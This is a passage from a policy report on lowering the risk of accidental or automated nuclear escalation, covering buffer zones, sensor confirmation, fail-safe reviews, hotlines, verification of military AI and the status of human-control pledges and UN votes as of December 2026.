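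Distance helps most against slow weapons. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cross a 60-kilometre buffer zone, but a missile at 3,000 kilometres an hour takes little more than a minute. Satellites can show whether launchers have left the zone, but withdrawing them leaves that territory less well defended. At sea, moving each country's missile submarines away from the other's coast greatly reduced the risk in Barrett and colleagues' model, but countries do not want to reveal where their submarines are.

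A policy of riding out an attack gives leaders the most time, but it requires them to absorb the first strike. Outsiders can't verify such a promise, because a president could abandon it at any moment. A rival could more easily check physical steps, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, but putting the warheads back during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges @UN Disarmament* (News India Times, 2026) reports that India has promoted a UN resolution since 1998 that warns about arsenals on hair-trigger alert.

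### Fewer false alarms and accidents

Any state can require matching readings from two independent types of sensor before it acts. This requires a second set of sensors and adds minutes of waiting for their readings. Software that combines the readings should leave the raw data from each sensor visible, or one software fault could make both unreliable. A rival can see radars and satellites, but not whether commanders wait for matching readings.

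A fail-safe review is a regular, independent examination of how a country's nuclear systems might allow an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that engineers can test a system adequately and that it will mostly behave as designed. AI also comes largely from commercial firms, and few people there or in nuclear operations understand both fields. A useful review would need experts from each, and would have to examine the launch system as well as the intelligence and targeting software that shapes what leaders believe.

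Reviews of automated military systems cost much less than new weapons, and a state can carry one out without negotiating with anyone. But they can miss faults that nobody thinks to look for, and a software update may make their findings outdated. A government can announce that it has held a review, but it is unlikely to publish the weaknesses it found.

Notification prevents a harmless launch from looking like an attack. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Giving notice takes little effort, and the other side can use its sensors to check whether the launch matches the notice. But the notice has to reach the right people. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in 1995, but the message didn't reach the radar crews.

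Rivals could share warning data, so that each could ask what the other's sensors had detected. In 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow for this purpose, but it never opened. One drawback is that sharing data reveals something about how good a state's sensors are. A state that suspected an attack might also distrust reassuring data from its rival, so the centre would probably have been most useful for alarms about a third country.

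### Less to gain from striking first

Survivable forces reduce the reward for a first strike and make every kind of waiting less risky. A state can build them on its own, but submarines and mobile missiles are expensive, and the state has to keep them hidden. Cutting each missile's warheads from three to one is easier to verify. Inspectors could count warheads under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, but it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. According to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), this left strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. President Trump has since called for talks with both Russia and China, according to a White House statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

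A state can also avoid threatening its rival's second strike. It could keep radars that warn of nuclear attack off its target lists, stop following the rival's missile submarines, or limit its own missile defences. The state would give up a real military advantage, and the rival might use a protected radar to direct conventional attacks. Outsiders can count large interceptor sites, but they cannot inspect a target list or prove that nobody has hacked a command network.

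Under a narrower arrangement, India and Pakistan exchange lists each January of the nuclear facilities they have promised not to attack. If the Arms Control Association is right that India struck infrastructure connected to nuclear weapons in 2025, either India broke its promise or the lists left out important sites.

### Hotlines and accidents

A government may need to convince its enemy that a shot it fired was a mistake. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it publicly. Pakistan did not retaliate. A battery set to retaliate automatically for any missile from across the border might have fired within seconds.

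Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. A hotline is inexpensive and easy to test, but it only works if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A hotline is also too slow for an exchange that is over in four minutes, unless a cap or a pause gives people time to use it.

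Even when the call goes through, the other side may not believe it. Suppose Belmark thinks a strike by Aran is equally likely to be a mistake or an attack. Aran would call to say it was a mistake 90 per cent of the time if it was one, and 80 per cent of the time if it was an attack, to gain time. The call would raise Belmark's estimate of the chance of a mistake only from 50 to 53 per cent.

A signal is more convincing when the sender gives up something valuable to send it. Aran could reveal where its other drones are and let Belmark shoot them down. If Aran would do that 90 per cent of the time after a mistake, but only 10 per cent of the time in a real attack, Belmark's estimate of the chance of a mistake would rise to 90 per cent. The two sides could also agree in advance on a distress code for lost drones, which an automated battery could recognise within its eight seconds. An attacker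 might copy the code, so the battery should hold fire only for a single aircraft and only for a short time.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). One proposed use of the channel is to tell the other government when an autonomous system has done something that could look like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats ahead of Washington*.

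The channel still needs rules. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for* that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents to them. They would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and probably to assign technical staff. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

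Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement for military systems, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. That agreement used notification and shared information to make American and Soviet ships less likely to misread each other, though Horowitz thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. The new agreement would encourage states to share information about autonomous systems in the field and to notify each other of accidents. It remains a proposal, and Horowitz expects it to work best in peacetime.

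### Checking software

Schelling pointed out that inspectors can count radars but can't check a commander's threshold. Software presents the same problem, because a state could let inspectors read its code and then change it after they left. Horowitz adds that openness might help a rival make its own military AI more reliable and therefore more effective.

This objection is much stronger against some measures than others. Aran's one-missile cap lowers the loop gain even if Belmark never hears of it. Human approval and fail-safe reviews can also prevent a mistaken strike without the rival knowing about them. Verification matters more for the cycle of fear, because Belmark's alert level depends on what it believes about Aran. It also matters for any measure that a state will adopt only if its rival does the same.

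States can sometimes limit a weapon's hardware instead of relying on promises about its software. A launcher that holds one missile and takes 10 minutes to reload can fire only once before it has to pause, and inspectors can check both its capacity and its reload time. Armed forces will resist such limits because they make the weapon less effective. States could also share safety methods that do not improve a weapon's performance. Horowitz compares these to permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, but admits that nobody yet knows what the equivalent for AI would be.

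### Agreements as of December 2026

The main pledges of human control over nuclear weapons are statements and national policies, not treaties. In War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp call the November 2024 statement by the United States and China a valuable first step that leaves much to do. The Arms Control Association is less satisfied, noting that states have no agreed way to hold one another to account and that nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice.

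American policy, as written, is broader. The 2022 nuclear review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, which should cover the assessment of warnings as well as the launch. Congress endorsed human control in its defence law for 2025. For other weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgement, a term that Brown, Gould and Hamilton call vague. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

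Russia has made no comparable public pledge. India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and offered to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal agreement.

Sixty states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sets voluntary norms for military AI in general. UN votes show wide support for going further, but also a change in the American position. The table gives the results from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons, as Speaker Warns*, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

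| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee vote, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| Military AI, committee vote, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | For | Against |
| Military AI, General Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, General Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against |

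The last resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain and France also voted against it, although both have publicly committed to human control. The resolution's demand covers the whole command network, so it goes further than a promise that a person will make the launch decision. The United States also argued in October 2026 that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

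States have also failed to agree at larger nuclear conferences. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that the treaty's 2026 Review Conference ended in May without consensus. On 4 December the 75 members of a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear powers to ensure human control. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that all nine states with nuclear weapons did not attend.

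Talks on autonomous weapons have gone slightly better. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an international instrument. In November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave experts two years to develop one, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The members left open whether it would be legally binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any of them can block a treaty there.
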